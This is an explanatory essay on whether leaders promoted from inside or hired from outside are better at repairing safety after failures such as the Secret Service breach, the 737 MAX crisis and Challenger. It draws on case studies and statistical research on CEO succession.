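# Insiders or Outsiders: Who Should Lead Reform After a Safety Failure?

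## Who counts as an insider or an outsider, and what does a safety reform have to change?

After a serious safety failure, an organisation often needs a new leader to carry out reforms. It can promote someone who made a career there or bring in someone from elsewhere. Governments and company boards have faced this choice after lost spacecraft, air crashes, oil spills and nuclear plant shutdowns, and AI developers now face it too. Management researchers have studied the same choice for decades, but they have mostly judged the results by profit.

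On 19 September 2014 a man with a knife climbed the White House fence and ran deep into the building. Four former officials then reviewed the US Secret Service, which guards the president, for its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). They found the agency "insular" and wanted a director from outside (Caldwell 2014, *Panel suggests major changes at the Secret Service*). In February 2015 President Obama instead chose Joseph Clancy, a 27-year veteran of the agency who was already acting director. Obama's spokesman argued that Clancy had been candid about the agency's faults and had the credibility inside it to fix them, which was "in some ways" the best of both worlds (Pickler and Caldwell 2015, *Obama names Joseph Clancy to lead Secret Service*).

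The two sides were closer than that suggests. Mark Filip, one of the four reviewers, explained their advice at a hearing printed as the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *U.S. Secret Service* (2015). Filip thought that, "all things equal", an outsider would find it easier to rethink priorities and make hard decisions about personnel without regard to old friendships, but he allowed that an insider who brought in an outside team might be the right person. So the two sides disagreed about which the agency lacked more, independence or inside credibility.

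### Insiders, outsiders and the people in between

An insider is a leader who has spent most of their career in the organisation they are to reform. An outsider comes from elsewhere, and it matters whether they come from the same field. An industry outsider, such as an airline manager who moves to a rival airline, comes from the same field. A cross-industry outsider, such as a nuclear plant manager who joins an AI developer, comes from a different one.

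*CEO selection as risk-taking* (Quigley, Hambrick and colleagues, 2019) draws on a theory of managerial skill that explains why the distance matters. Some skills, such as general judgement, are useful anywhere. Others, including knowledge of an industry's technology and regulators, are useful only within that industry. The rest consist of knowing one firm's culture and key people, and are useful only there. An outsider from the same industry lacks only these firm-specific skills. An outsider from another industry starts with general skills and has to learn much more, including how the equipment fails.

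Then there is the returner, a former insider who comes back after a career elsewhere.

Statistical studies need cruder rules because they cover too many careers to judge individually. Quigley and colleagues count as an outsider anyone who joined the firm within two years of taking over. By that rule, 445 of the 1,027 new chief executives in their sample of US public companies (43 per cent) were outsiders. *The Market for CEOs* (Cziraki and Jenter, 2020) uses a twelve-month cutoff and adds a class of "external insiders", made up of former employees and current or former board members. Of the 1,256 appointments it covers at the largest US companies, 72 per cent were internal promotions, 8.4 per cent were external insiders and 19.6 per cent were true outsiders.

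Part of the gap between 43 and 19.6 per cent must come from the samples, since Quigley and colleagues included smaller companies, and Cziraki and Jenter found that smaller companies promote from within less often. The definitions also matter, because counting external insiders as outsiders would raise the 19.6 per cent figure to about 28 per cent.

Leaders appointed after safety failures are fairly often hard to classify under these rules. Clancy joined the Secret Service in 1984, retired in 2011, spent three years in the private sector and returned in October 2014, according to the Secret Service (2017). David Calhoun became Boeing's chief executive in January 2020, during the crisis over the 737 MAX airliner. He had spent 26 years at General Electric, some of them in aircraft engines, and had sat on Boeing's board since 2009, according to Boeing (2020). Robert Dudley took over BP in October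 2010, after the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. He had come from Amoco, another oil company, after the two merged in 1998, according to BP's *Directorate Change* (2010).

| Leader | Where most of the career was | Two-year rule | Classes in Cziraki and Jenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clancy, Secret Service | Inside | Outsider, if the clock restarts on his return | External insider |
| Calhoun, Boeing | Outside | Outsider, unless joining the board counts as arrival | External insider |
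| Dudley, BP | Outside, if Amoco counts as a separate company | Insider | Internal promotion |

A rule that could classify Clancy as an outsider is clearly wrong for this purpose. Three years away is also short for "a career elsewhere", so he is better described as an insider with a gap than as a returner.

The other two are harder to classify. People ask about a leader's origin to learn how well the person knows the organization and whether the person has friends to protect or past decisions to defend. Calhoun was an outsider by career because he had never worked his way up through Boeing, but he had been a director for ten years and, like an insider, shared responsibility for what the board oversaw. Dudley began as an industry outsider, but twelve years at BP and its Russian joint venture had made him an insider for most purposes. Before the spill, his responsibilities had included BP's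 activities in the Americas.

### Which post?

Advice to hire an outsider is incomplete unless it specifies the job. A chief executive or agency director controls budgets, promotions and the pace of work. A head of safety runs checks and gives advice, and may or may not have the power to stop work. Board members appoint and dismiss the chief executive but do not manage daily work. An independent monitor is an outside body that checks the reform and reports to a regulator, a court or the public.

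Organisations have filled these posts from different places. In October 2019 Boeing kept Dennis Muilenburg as chief executive, but made Calhoun chairman in his place and promised to add a director with deep safety experience (Boeing, 2019). The Secret Service was led by a career agent, Clancy, and had outside reviewers. One of them, the DHS Office of Inspector General, reviewed the agency's response to the 2014 panel's recommendations and sent Clancy its findings in *The Secret Service Has Taken Action to Address the Recommendations* (2016).

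Rank also matters, because an organisation can hire many outsiders and still leave every important decision to insiders. Joseph Hagin, another member of the panel, told the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform that the Secret Service already employed specialists in technology and human resources. They never held the most senior job in their area, and Hagin thought this made change difficult.

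Research on leadership and safety does little to distinguish the posts. Singh, Maistrello and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that senior managers can improve workplace safety, but found that studies and international standards define "senior management" differently.

### What the new leader has to change

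Safety practice means the checks, staffing, reporting channels and rules for stopping work that an organisation uses to prevent harm. At the Secret Service, it had measurably decayed. Danielle Gray, also of the panel, testified that the average uniformed officer had received about 25 minutes of training in the 2013 fiscal year. The panel wanted these officers to spend at least a tenth of their time in training, or roughly 200 hours in an ordinary working year. A leader with money and authority can close a gap like that by hiring people and changing the rota.

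Safety culture is harder to reach. It consists of the shared habits and expectations that decide whether people raise risks and whether managers act on them. The *Safety Culture Policy Statement* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civil nuclear plants, gives a widely used definition. It describes core values and behaviours that come from a collective commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". The reference to competing goals matters most, because nearly everyone favours safety when it conflicts with nothing else. The culture shows when a schedule or a budget is at stake.

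The NRC's *Traits of a Positive Safety Culture* describes this in terms of conduct. For example, leaders should show their commitment in their decisions, people should identify problems promptly and correct them, and employees should feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC does not treat the statement as a regulation and lets each organisation decide how to apply it. It probably has no alternative, since no inspector can order people to trust their managers. Secret Service agents lacked that trust. Representative Elijah Cummings told the hearing that they had felt more comfortable taking their concerns to Congress than to their own superiors.

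Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a launch, a production line or a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) on safety grounds. It belongs partly to practice and partly to culture. The power has to be recognised because formal authority is of little use if everyone knows that its holder will lose their job by using it.

An older engineering idea helps to show what such a power needs behind it. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, who treats safety as a property of the machines, the people and the institutions together. In her scheme anyone or anything that controls a hazardous process has to meet four conditions:

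1. a goal, which includes the safety limits to enforce;
2. the ability to act on the process;
3. feedback about the state it is in;
4. a working model of how it behaves.

A board can give a new head of safety the goal and the power to act on the day of the appointment. Feedback depends on a culture in which people lower down speak up. The leader's model of the process has to come from experience, either their own or that of someone they listen to. Leveson argues that accidents often happen when the controller's model does not match the real process. A newcomer with full authority to stop work but a poor model may halt the wrong things or let the dangerous one continue.

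### Error or dishonesty

What needs repair also depends on the kind of failure. After a competence failure, caused by error or lack of skill, the organisation has to learn to do something better. If the failure came from concealment or other dishonesty (an integrity failure), the organisation also has to persuade regulators, customers and its own staff to believe what it tells them, and a leader who was close to the concealment starts at a disadvantage.

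In *Investor perceptions of CEO successor selection in the wake of integrity and competence failures*, Connelly, Ketchen and colleagues (2016) tested whether investors make this distinction. They used policy capturing, in which people judge a series of constructed cases so that researchers can work out which features influence them. After an integrity failure, investors viewed outside and interim successors favourably and insiders unfavourably. After a competence failure, they still viewed outsiders favourably but were ambivalent about insiders. The study measured how investors view an appointment, not whether it prevents another accident.

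It can take a long investigation to determine which of the two kinds of failure occurred. The Secret Service's first reports about how far the White House intruder got were wrong, and he had reached the Green Room. The false reports were a further failure of competence if officials had misunderstood what happened, and something worse if they knew.

### Why success is hard to measure

Serious accidents are rare even in organisations that are doing badly, so a few years without one don't show that a safety reform has worked. An organisation that suffers one disaster every ten years on average, at random, has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through any five years without one, with no reform at all. Even a new leader who halves the risk raises that chance to only about 78 per cent, so five years without a disaster are weak evidence of how good the leader is. At the old rate of risk, the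 chance of avoiding disaster by luck alone would fall below 5 per cent only after about thirty years.

Smaller incidents are more common, but counts of them can mislead because an organisation can count only what people report, and a good reform changes how much they report. Suppose 100 hazardous events happen in a year and staff report 20 of them. A new leader cuts the events to 75 and wins enough trust that staff report 45. Hazardous events have fallen by a quarter, but the official figure has more than doubled. A leader who frightens people into silence can lower the official figure even while hazardous events increase.

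The Secret Service's records had this sort of problem. Thomas Perrelli, the panel's fourth member, testified that agents routinely logged a standard day of eight hours plus two even when they worked 17, 18 or 20. If a new director had persuaded them to log their actual hours, recorded overwork would have risen sharply even if no one had worked more.

Another approach is to count completed reforms. The 2014 panel made 19 recommendations. *U.S. Secret Service* (2022), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the agency had taken action on 13 of them after seven years. This count is useful, but it only measures activity, because an agency could act on all 19 and still leave the site it protects easy to break into.

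Selection effects distort comparisons across many organisations, because outsiders tend to take over organisations that are already in trouble. Cziraki and Jenter found that companies in the bottom fifth for recent stock returns chose an outsider 29 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for companies in the top fifth. A simple comparison of results under the two kinds of leader would therefore make outsiders look bad because of problems they inherited.

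The distortion can also favor outsiders. A company that has just had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year, whoever is in charge, because the bad results were partly bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Outsiders hired after such a year get credit for a recovery that would have happened without them.

Quigley and colleagues partly addressed both problems by pairing each outsider, where they could, with an insider who took over in the same industry and year, at a company whose return on assets had been within one percentage point of that of the outsider's company. This produced 133 pairs. Matching can account only for what researchers can observe, and they acknowledge that a board's internal politics or appetite for risk could still affect both the choice of leader and the result. Matching is harder for safety, because there is no equivalent of return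 on assets that every organisation publishes each year.

Reforms also tend to come several at a time. The Secret Service panel asked for a new director, 85 more agents, 200 more officers, far more training and a better fence at about the same time. If the intrusions had stopped, nobody could have known how much the new director had contributed.

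## Why might either kind of leader do better?

Results seldom show which kind of leader is better at repairing safety, so boards and governments choose largely on argument. Most of the arguments concern what a leader knows and whom they would have to upset. Quigley and colleagues complain that researchers tend to emphasize the advantages of whichever type suits their own theory, without acknowledging that both have drawbacks. The complaint is fair, because each of the usual claims has a reasonable counterargument.

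### The case for an insider

Insiders know where the hazards are, including undocumented ones. Every workplace has workarounds, the unofficial methods people use when the official one is slow or impossible. *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology* (Burawoy, 1982) retells an example from a gypsum plant that the sociologist Alvin Gouldner studied between 1948 and 1951. The plant had a no-smoking rule, but people followed it only when the safety inspector visited. Anyone who had worked there for a month would have known this, but a new manager who relied on the rulebook would have thought that nobody smoked.

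But an insider can know about a shortcut and still not see it as a hazard. Someone who has watched it work for twenty years has what feels like good evidence that it is safe, and has probably taken it themselves.

Engineers are also more likely to trust someone they know, and a leader needs that trust to hear bad news. Amy Edmondson, an organisational psychologist at Harvard, told Aerospace America in 2024 that the downside of speaking up falls on the person who does it, while the whole company shares the benefit. In most organisations, bad news therefore reaches senior executives slowly, and they stay fairly happy while people on the front line can see trouble coming. An engineer who has worked with the new boss for fifteen years can at least judge what will happen to them if they speak up.

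But engineers also remember who ignored them. Edmondson had read that some Boeing employees spoke up in earlier years but were ignored, and that a few became known as troublemakers. A manager promoted from among those who didn't listen would have to overcome that history. The colleagues who trust an insider most are also often those who made decisions with them, so they may share the blame for the failure. The insider then has to investigate friends, which was Mark Filip's worry about the Secret Service.

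An insider can also start reform sooner. Lauterbach and Weisberg (1996), in *Top management Successions*, note that an external manager has to get through an induction period and may meet opposition. Delay is dangerous after an accident because the same fault may exist in every other aircraft or plant the company runs. Yet Lauterbach and Weisberg also describe the internal candidate as someone who helped to develop the existing strategy and is unlikely to disrupt it, or the culture and control structure around it. That continuity is an advantage in a healthy company, but after a safety failure the control structure may be what failed.

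Insiders' advantage in speed is also smaller than it seems. An outsider can order a general halt on the first morning, since that takes authority but little knowledge. Knowledge becomes essential later, when someone has to decide what can safely restart.

### How people stop seeing a danger

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist, gave the worry about familiarity its best-known form in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. She coined the term normalisation of deviance for the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. In outline, it works like this:

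1. A piece of equipment behaves in a way its designers did not expect. A seal that should never wear, for example, shows some wear.
2. Engineers take the problem seriously, study it and find reasons to think that a margin of safety remains.
3. Managers formally accept the risk, and the operation goes ahead.
4. Nothing bad happens, so people now regard a worn seal as a known condition and no longer as a warning.
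5. The next seal shows slightly more wear. People compare it with the last one they accepted, when they should compare it with the original design.

The cycle can repeat many times, and each round adds only a little risk to what everyone has already agreed to.

A run of successful flights, like a few years without an accident, is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If the worn seal had a one in fifty chance of causing a disaster on each flight, there would still be about a 67 per cent chance of twenty flights without a disaster.

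Edmondson describes the idea a little differently, as a state in which an organisation has rules but people don't take them seriously because nothing ever goes wrong. In Vaughan's account, people mostly did follow the rules, and the standard of acceptable risk shifted as they did so. A strict leader, whether an insider or an outsider, can deal with people who ignore a rule. But if everyone is obeying a rule that has become too lax, stricter enforcement achieves nothing, and somebody has to ask why the limit is where it is.

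### The case for an outsider

That person is more likely to be an outsider, who took no part in the earlier rounds of acceptance and has no reason to defend them. Quigley and colleagues say more generally that outsiders are less attached to how a firm has always done things.

A newcomer notices everything strange, but much of it is harmless. Quigley and colleagues warn that an outsider who fits the firm badly may not understand its strengths and limitations, and may make serious mistakes as a result. Some workarounds exist because the official procedure is dangerous, and a new leader who bans them makes the workplace less safe. Outsiders also lose their fresh perspective after a few years, once they have approved exceptions of their own.

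Outsiders may also be less independent than their supporters say. They may owe nothing to the people below them, but whoever appointed them may have views on reform. *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2012) found that 39 per cent of the departing chief executives in its sample stayed on as chair for at least a year, and 26 per cent for at least three. Quigley and Hambrick expected such chairs to favour their own policies, which leaves the successor less room to change anything. An outsider hired after an accident therefore has little independence if the person who ran the company before it stays on as chair.

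Outsiders may owe their subordinates little, but they still depend on them for information. After a failure, the people who best understand what happened are often those whose decisions are in question. A new leader who keeps them will get their version of events, but dismissing them means losing much of what they know.

A board that hires from outside usually wants change, and everyone in the organisation knows it. This mandate may help an outsider, but the board could give one to an insider too. *Managerial Succession and Strategic Change* (Björkman and Blichner, 1990) gives several explanations for why new managers and major changes of direction tend to arrive together. A single cause, such as a crisis, may produce both, or the new leader may be responding to people outside the organisation who expect change. On either explanation, a board that publicly told a career insider to change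 everything might get much the same result as one that hired an outsider.

A mandate can also provoke resistance, but any new leader would face some of the resistance that people blame on outsiders. *Managerial Succession and Organizational Effectiveness* (Grusky, 1963) studied sixteen professional baseball teams from 1921 to 1941 and from 1951 to 1958. Teams that changed managers more often tended to finish lower, with rank correlations between turnover and success of −0.40 in the earlier period and −0.60 in the later one. Grusky thought that losing led teams to fire their managers, and that each new manager upset the players' working relationships and informal alliances, which led to more losing. Grusky suggested that whether a successor came from inside or outside might affect how much instability followed, but did not test this.

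### Two factories, two newcomers

Gouldner's study of a gypsum plant is the classic warning about new managers. For years a manager known as Old Doug (all names are fictitious) ran the plant leniently, and the workers were loyal and cooperative in return. Gouldner (1954), in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, called this "the indulgency pattern". Old Doug died in 1948. Senior management replaced him with Vincent Peele, a strict and insecure man, to increase production, according to Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy*.

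Peele brought in new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision. He stopped injured workers from using the sample room to recuperate, and he replaced some of the old lieutenants. Burawoy explains that the rules made Peele more independent of head office, gave him a justification for his behaviour and let him check on subordinates he did not trust. As a newcomer, Peele could not rely on what people told him, so he used rules instead. The workers lost their motivation and eventually walked out in a wildcat strike, one without official union backing, although another manager had replaced Peele by then.

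The workers apparently did not object to strictness about safety. Managers and workers had agreed on the plant's safety rules together, and managers upheld them mainly by educating people. Managers imposed the rule against absenteeism, with punishments for breaking it, and the miners successfully resisted it. Burawoy doubts that joint rule-making can go much further, because managers who will share decisions about safety rules may still insist on deciding how the work is organised. At the gypsum plant, management would not let workers help set the speed of the machines. This limit is a problem for a safety reformer, since the speed of work is often the hazard.

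*The importance of diagnosis in implementing successful organization change* (Carter, 1976) describes a contrasting case, drawn from a condensed version of Robert Guest's 1962 book about a car plant. In 1953 the plant, called "Plant Y", was the worst of the six assembly plants in its division, and its safety record was last or next to last. Headquarters bombarded the manager with orders, and he passed the pressure on to those below him. One superintendent said that the plant ran on fear. After a costly unofficial walkout, the division retired the manager and brought in Matthew Cooley, who had shown at another plant that he could raise efficiency.

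Cooley's superiors gave him a free hand and advised him to "clear out the dead wood", but only three of the 300 salaried staff were dismissed or asked to resign. Cooley wrote to each foreman asking for an invitation to visit his section, and got permission to start cutting the long overtime hours. He also set up weekly meetings where inspectors and production supervisors discussed critical problems and eventually agreed on what counted as acceptable quality. He first requested capital to improve working conditions, including exhaust fans, heaters and a better cafeteria, and turned to the obsolete machinery afterwards.

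Hennessey (1962), reviewing Guest's *Organizational Change*, reports that by 1956 the plant had gone from bottom to top on most measures. According to Carter, labour costs fell by 14 per cent and grievances dropped to the lowest level in the division. Safety improved less, to fourth place. Carter thought even that remarkable because car assembly is more dangerous than many kinds of production, but the other plants in the ranking also assembled cars. Some foremen feared that middle managers would go back to threats without Cooley's example, but the plant continued to improve after he left for a higher post.

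Both men were new to the plants they took over, so coming from outside cannot by itself explain why one reform caused conflict and the other worked. Cooley asked people what was wrong before he changed things and used what his subordinates knew, whereas Peele treated the same kind of knowledge as a threat. Their superiors had also asked for different things. Peele was there to raise output, while Cooley's bosses stopped sending daily orders and told him they did not care what he did so long as he got the plant out of its mess.

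Their workers also felt differently about the previous manager. Peele followed a lenient man whom people missed, while Cooley's predecessor had been feared. Gouldner noticed that workers often idealise a departed manager, even one they disliked at the time, and called this the "Rebecca Myth", after Daphne du Maurier's novel about a second wife who lives in the shadow of the first. Cooley faced little of this idealisation.

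Money and markets may have mattered as much as either man. Burawoy points out that the gypsum plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the old arrangement. By then the company was installing $1.5 million of new machinery, a project begun before Old Doug died. It also faced stiffer competition after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Burawoy thinks the crackdown could well have happened without a new manager. Cooley, by contrast, had a booming car market and a division willing to pay for improvements.

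Two other points weaken this success story as evidence. Guest began his full study of the recovery in 1956, after hearing that the plant had changed, so he was studying a known success. The plant had also ranked at the bottom, so regression to the mean would probably have brought some improvement under any manager. However, his team had interviewed people there before Cooley arrived, so his bleak account of that period doesn't depend on memory.

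### What the leader knows and what the board knows

Two theories suggest that outsiders' results should vary like this. One is human-capital theory, which distinguishes general and industry skills from those specific to a firm, and it concerns how much the leader knows about the firm. A board that hires an outsider is betting that the broader skills matter more in its situation and that it can find better ones elsewhere. The results may be outstanding if the board is right, but the new leader may blunder badly if it has underrated the value of knowing the firm.

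Information-asymmetry theory concerns how much the board knows about a candidate. Directors have usually watched an internal candidate for years but know an outsider mostly by reputation. Candidates understand their own weaknesses better than the board does and have good reason to hide them, so an outsider is more likely to be an unpleasant surprise. But the board can also miss an outsider's strengths, and some outsiders turn out far better than expected.

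Quigley and colleagues combine the two theories and conclude that outsiders are riskier hires, more likely than insiders to do very well or very badly. Their data on company profits fit this conclusion.

Whether extra risk is bad depends on how much has to change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that insiders and outsiders improve safety by the same amount on average, that both groups' results follow a bell curve, and that outsiders' results are one and a half times as spread out. About 2.3 per cent of insiders will then fall two insider standard deviations or more below the average, against about 9.1 per cent of outsiders. An organisation that is basically sound, and has most to fear from a leader who makes things worse, should prefer the insider. The same percentages apply equally far above the average, so if only an exceptional improvement would make the organisation safe, the outsider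 is about four times as likely to deliver it.

A safety failure also weakens the board's main reason for confidence in insiders, which is that it knows them. Directors learn much of what they know about their managers from the company's reports, which may have given no warning of the accident. If managers concealed something, the directors may know less about the internal candidates than they think. They will still know these candidates better than they know an outsider, but the difference is smaller than in an ordinary succession.

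### Does expertise matter more than origin?

Perhaps a safety reformer most needs a thorough understanding of the technology, and where they gained it matters less. In Nancy Leveson's framework, anyone who controls a hazardous process needs a working model of how it behaves. An expert from a rival firm brings most of that model without an insider's old friendships. Experts also depend less on subordinates because they can tell when an answer is evasive.

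The statistical evidence is thin. Quigley and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Bailey and Helfat, which compared chief executives hired from the same industry with those hired from other industries. Profits varied more, both up and down, under the second group. This could be because knowing the industry protects a leader from large mistakes, but it could equally be because boards know less about candidates from other industries and so misjudge them more often. The sample was very small and the study measured profit, so it doesn't show that leaders who know the industry do better on average or that they improve safety.

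Vaughan's work also gives a reason for doubt, because the expertise that helps a leader find a danger also helps them explain it away. The people who normalise a technical risk are often experts, since it takes expertise to produce a convincing analysis of why a worn seal is acceptable. A less knowledgeable person might just have been alarmed by the wear.

"Expertise" can mean knowing how a machine works or knowing how to run a dangerous operation, with its inspections, reporting and decisions to stop. People who want AI developers to hire from nuclear power and aviation are counting on the second kind to carry over. Cooley knew how to run a factory, but when he wanted to fix the trim department, one of the worst bottlenecks, he and his production manager started by asking its foremen for suggestions.

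A leader who cannot follow the technical argument has to trust whoever makes it, and that handicap probably outweighs most advantages of being an insider or an outsider. Among candidates who can follow it, the choice between insider and outsider still matters, because an expert who helped to accept the old risks will find it harder to reconsider them.

### What to look for

If these arguments are right, an inspector or an independent monitor should be able to see evidence for them well before the next accident.

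| What to observe | If the case for insiders is right | If the case for outsiders is right |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs in the first months | Insiders fix more hazards and reverse fewer of their own orders | Insiders fix the fault behind the accident, while outsiders also find others |
| Risks the organisation had formally accepted | Outsiders reopen many, then accept most of them again after study | Outsiders reopen many and end up rejecting a good share |
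| Concerns raised by staff | They rise sooner under insiders | They rise more under outsiders, especially concerns about senior people |
| Managers involved in the failure | Under outsiders they leave, and technical errors increase | Under insiders they stay, and the same decisions recur |

A good reform can increase the number of concerns people raise, so a monitor would have to compare that number with the hazards that independent inspectors find.

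If expertise matters, outsiders from the same industry should make about as few technical mistakes as insiders, and leaders from other fields should make more. The mistakes should be most common in decisions to restart work, which require the most detailed knowledge. If independence also matters, outsiders from the same industry should reject more of the risks the organization used to accept than insiders with equal expertise.

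## What do statistical studies of new leaders show?

Large studies comparing insiders and outsiders mostly measure profits, share prices or management scores. Studies that measure injuries or deaths seldom record where the leader came from. A board therefore has to combine the two sets of findings to judge which kind of leader repairs safety better. The first question is whether leaders affect safety much at all, because if they don't, their origin hardly matters.

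### How far leaders affect safety

Any effect chief executives have on injuries passes mostly through other people. Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016), in *Safety in the C-Suite*, studied this process in 54 organisations, using data from 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 employees. Where the chief executive gave safety priority, for example by paying for maintenance and training, the senior managers did so too. Supervisors followed the senior managers, and employees had fewer injuries. Tucker and Germain (2017), in *New Research*, say that a chief executive's direct influence is mainly on the senior managers, and that exaggerating it obscures the rest of the process. Germain was a vice president of the Saskatchewan Workers' Compensation Board, which funded the study.

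An earlier report from the same Canadian province, WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *SK Leadership Charter Project Final Report* (2013), shows the kind of evidence behind such findings. Senior managers rated how committed their top leaders were to safety, and employees reported their own injuries. Asking different people is sensible because one person's good mood can't affect both answers. But managers may also rate a leader as committed because few people are getting hurt.

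If influence works this way, a new chief executive who keeps the old senior team can expect a slow start, whether they came from inside or outside the organization. This idea also lends some support to Mark Filip's suggestion that an insider with an outside team might have suited the Secret Service.

Another study suggests that leaders' own values matter. The researchers, writing in Claims Journal, traced where more than 500 chief executives of large US companies had lived between the ages of five and fifteen, and how much damage natural disasters had done there. The tenth of chief executives with the most exposure to disaster damage went on to run companies with about 24 per cent fewer workplace injuries than comparable firms. Those companies were also more likely to invest in safety programmes and to ease heavy workloads.

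A company's present condition cannot have caused a flood decades ago, so this design avoids the common problem of reverse causation. Selection could still affect the results, because boards choose chief executives and careful companies may prefer people of a certain temperament. The most exposed tenth also includes only about fifty people. The study is better evidence that individual leaders can matter than of how much they matter, and childhood exposure to floods would not be a sensible basis for recruiting a chief executive.

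The link was strongest where the chief executive had more power relative to the board. Safety+Health's *Powerful CEOs seem to be better positioned to foster safe workplaces* reports that Finnish researchers found fewer injuries and illnesses at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board. So a leader's authority may matter as much as whether they are an insider or an outsider, although a powerful leader with the wrong priorities could presumably do more damage too. In their review of the evidence, Singh and colleagues found more injuries where senior managers were overconfident or focused on short-term results. They also found that long tenure can help.

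Evidence from English public hospitals gives the most reason to doubt that the choice of chief executive matters. *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) used data from 2000 to 2013 to study chief executives who moved from one hospital to another. Most chief executives had joined the National Health Service (NHS) early and won promotion by changing organisations, so they were often outsiders to the hospital but not to the NHS. If some were simply better at the job, their hospitals should have done well wherever they went. But an unusually good or bad result under a chief executive at one hospital typically did not recur at the next, whether the study measured clinical outcomes, finances, staff satisfaction or other results. Hospital boards evidently believed that individuals differed, because they persistently paid some much more than others.

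This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes to hire an executive who turned around a rival organisation, but there are reasons for caution. The executives who moved tended not to stay long, and Janke and colleagues found some evidence that results depended on time in the post and on the fit between manager and hospital. For most of the period the government's targets concerned money and waiting times, so executives probably focused on those. Size may also matter. The average hospital had about 4,500 employees, more than the largest organisation in the Canadian study, and a leader's priorities have to reach more people in a larger organisation. A revised version, *The role of top managers in the public sector* (2024), kept the main finding.

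In Chile, by contrast, changing who ran hospitals seems to have saved lives. The government introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for the chief executives of public hospitals. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, found that it cut hospital mortality by 8 per cent, and that a change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. The improvement came from the hospitals that recruited better chief executives. The study used data on more than 180 hospitals and on the education and careers of every public hospital manager from 2005 to 2019, according to Columbia Business School.

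The English and Chilean results can be reconciled. English boards mostly chose among people who had already managed parts of the health service, and moving them between jobs made little difference, whereas Chile changed the kind of person who got the job. Chile's result is also more relevant to a safety reformer, because deaths are much closer to safety than profit is, and because the people who lost out knew medicine, which was apparently no substitute for knowing how to run a hospital. However, the competition could have favoured either insiders or outsiders, so the gain is evidence that skill matters but not that either group makes better leaders.

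### Why an outsider is a bigger gamble

Quigley and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that chief executives account for about a quarter of the variation in companies' performance, so the choice of leader could matter. Their own study is the most careful comparison of insiders and outsiders. They measured performance by return on assets, which is a company's profit as a percentage of what it owns.

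The researchers subtracted the industry median from each company's return on assets, then compared the two years before the new leader's first year with up to four years after it. A company that went from three points below its industry's median to two points above it would score +5. They left out the handover year because its results belong at least as much to the departing leader and often include one-off accounting charges.

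On average, neither group changed much, with scores for the 582 insiders and the 445 outsiders both centred close to zero. This fits earlier work, cited by Quigley and colleagues, that found no difference in average improvement between matched insiders and outsiders. Other researchers have found an average difference in particular circumstances. A study co-written by Anthea Zhang of Rice University found that most companies seeking strategic change did better in the long term with an insider (reported in PropertyCasualty360, 2010), which suggests that wanting change is not enough reason to hire from outside.

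The clear difference was that results varied more under outsiders than under insiders, with more very good and very bad ones. Quigley and colleagues measured this variation in three samples using the standard deviation, which shows how widely results scatter around their average.

| Sample | Standard deviation, insiders | Standard deviation, outsiders | Changed by less than 2 points, insiders / outsiders | Changed by more than 6 points, insiders / outsiders |
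|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,027 successions | 7.08 | 9.24 | 45.3% / 24.7% | 27.2% / 39.8% |
| 133 pairs matched on industry, year and past profit | 5.00 | 6.18 | 53.3% / 43.6% | 21.1% / 25.6% |
| 326 pairs matched on likelihood of hiring an outsider | 8.03 | 9.10 | 42.6% / 35.0% | 27.6% / 35.6% |

For the 326 pairs, Quigley and colleagues estimated how likely each company had been to choose an outsider, based on factors such as its size, its past profits and whether it had an obvious successor. They then paired each company that hired an outsider with one that had similar odds but hired an insider. This accounts for more differences between companies than matching on past profit alone. In all three samples, the gap in spread was larger than chance would easily produce.

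The difference in spread also shrank as the comparison became fairer. Outsiders' results were about 31 per cent more spread out than insiders' in the full sample, 24 per cent in the 133 pairs and 13 per cent in the 326 pairs. So part of the raw difference probably reflects the kind of company that hires outsiders, which is the same selection effect as before.

Matching can't account for a board's appetite for risk, which might lead it both to hire an outsider and to approve bold plans. Quigley and colleagues therefore used instrumental variables. This method requires factors that change the odds of hiring an outsider but don't otherwise affect the result. They used whether the company already had a president or chief operating officer who could step up, and how many other firms in the industry it could hire from. Both affect the choice of leader, and neither has an obvious direct link to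 how far profits later move.

The test again found larger changes under outsiders, in either direction. The estimated effect was 0.96, on a scale where the average change was 1.33. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong 4.6 per cent of the time, just under the usual 5 per cent threshold. A simpler regression gave a much smaller effect, 0.31, but with stronger statistical evidence. The assumption about companies with no successor ready is also open to question, because such companies may be badly run in ways that make their results more erratic. Together with the matched samples, the test makes it likely that outsiders really are riskier, but how much riskier is uncertain.

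### A worked example

The 133 matched pairs show what the difference means in practice. Suppose that results for both groups follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve centred on zero, with the standard deviations of 5.00 and 6.18 in the table. A gain of more than 10 points is then two standard deviations above the average for an insider, but only about 1.6 for an outsider:

- insider: 10 ÷ 5.00 = 2.00, which gives a chance of about 2.3 per cent;
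- outsider: 10 ÷ 6.18 = 1.62, which gives a chance of about 5.3 per cent.

For both insiders and outsiders, a ten-point loss is as likely as a ten-point gain. Among 133 appointments of each kind, one would expect about three insiders and seven outsiders to achieve the gain, and the same numbers to suffer the loss. For a company with $1 billion of assets, ten points means $100 million a year relative to its industry.

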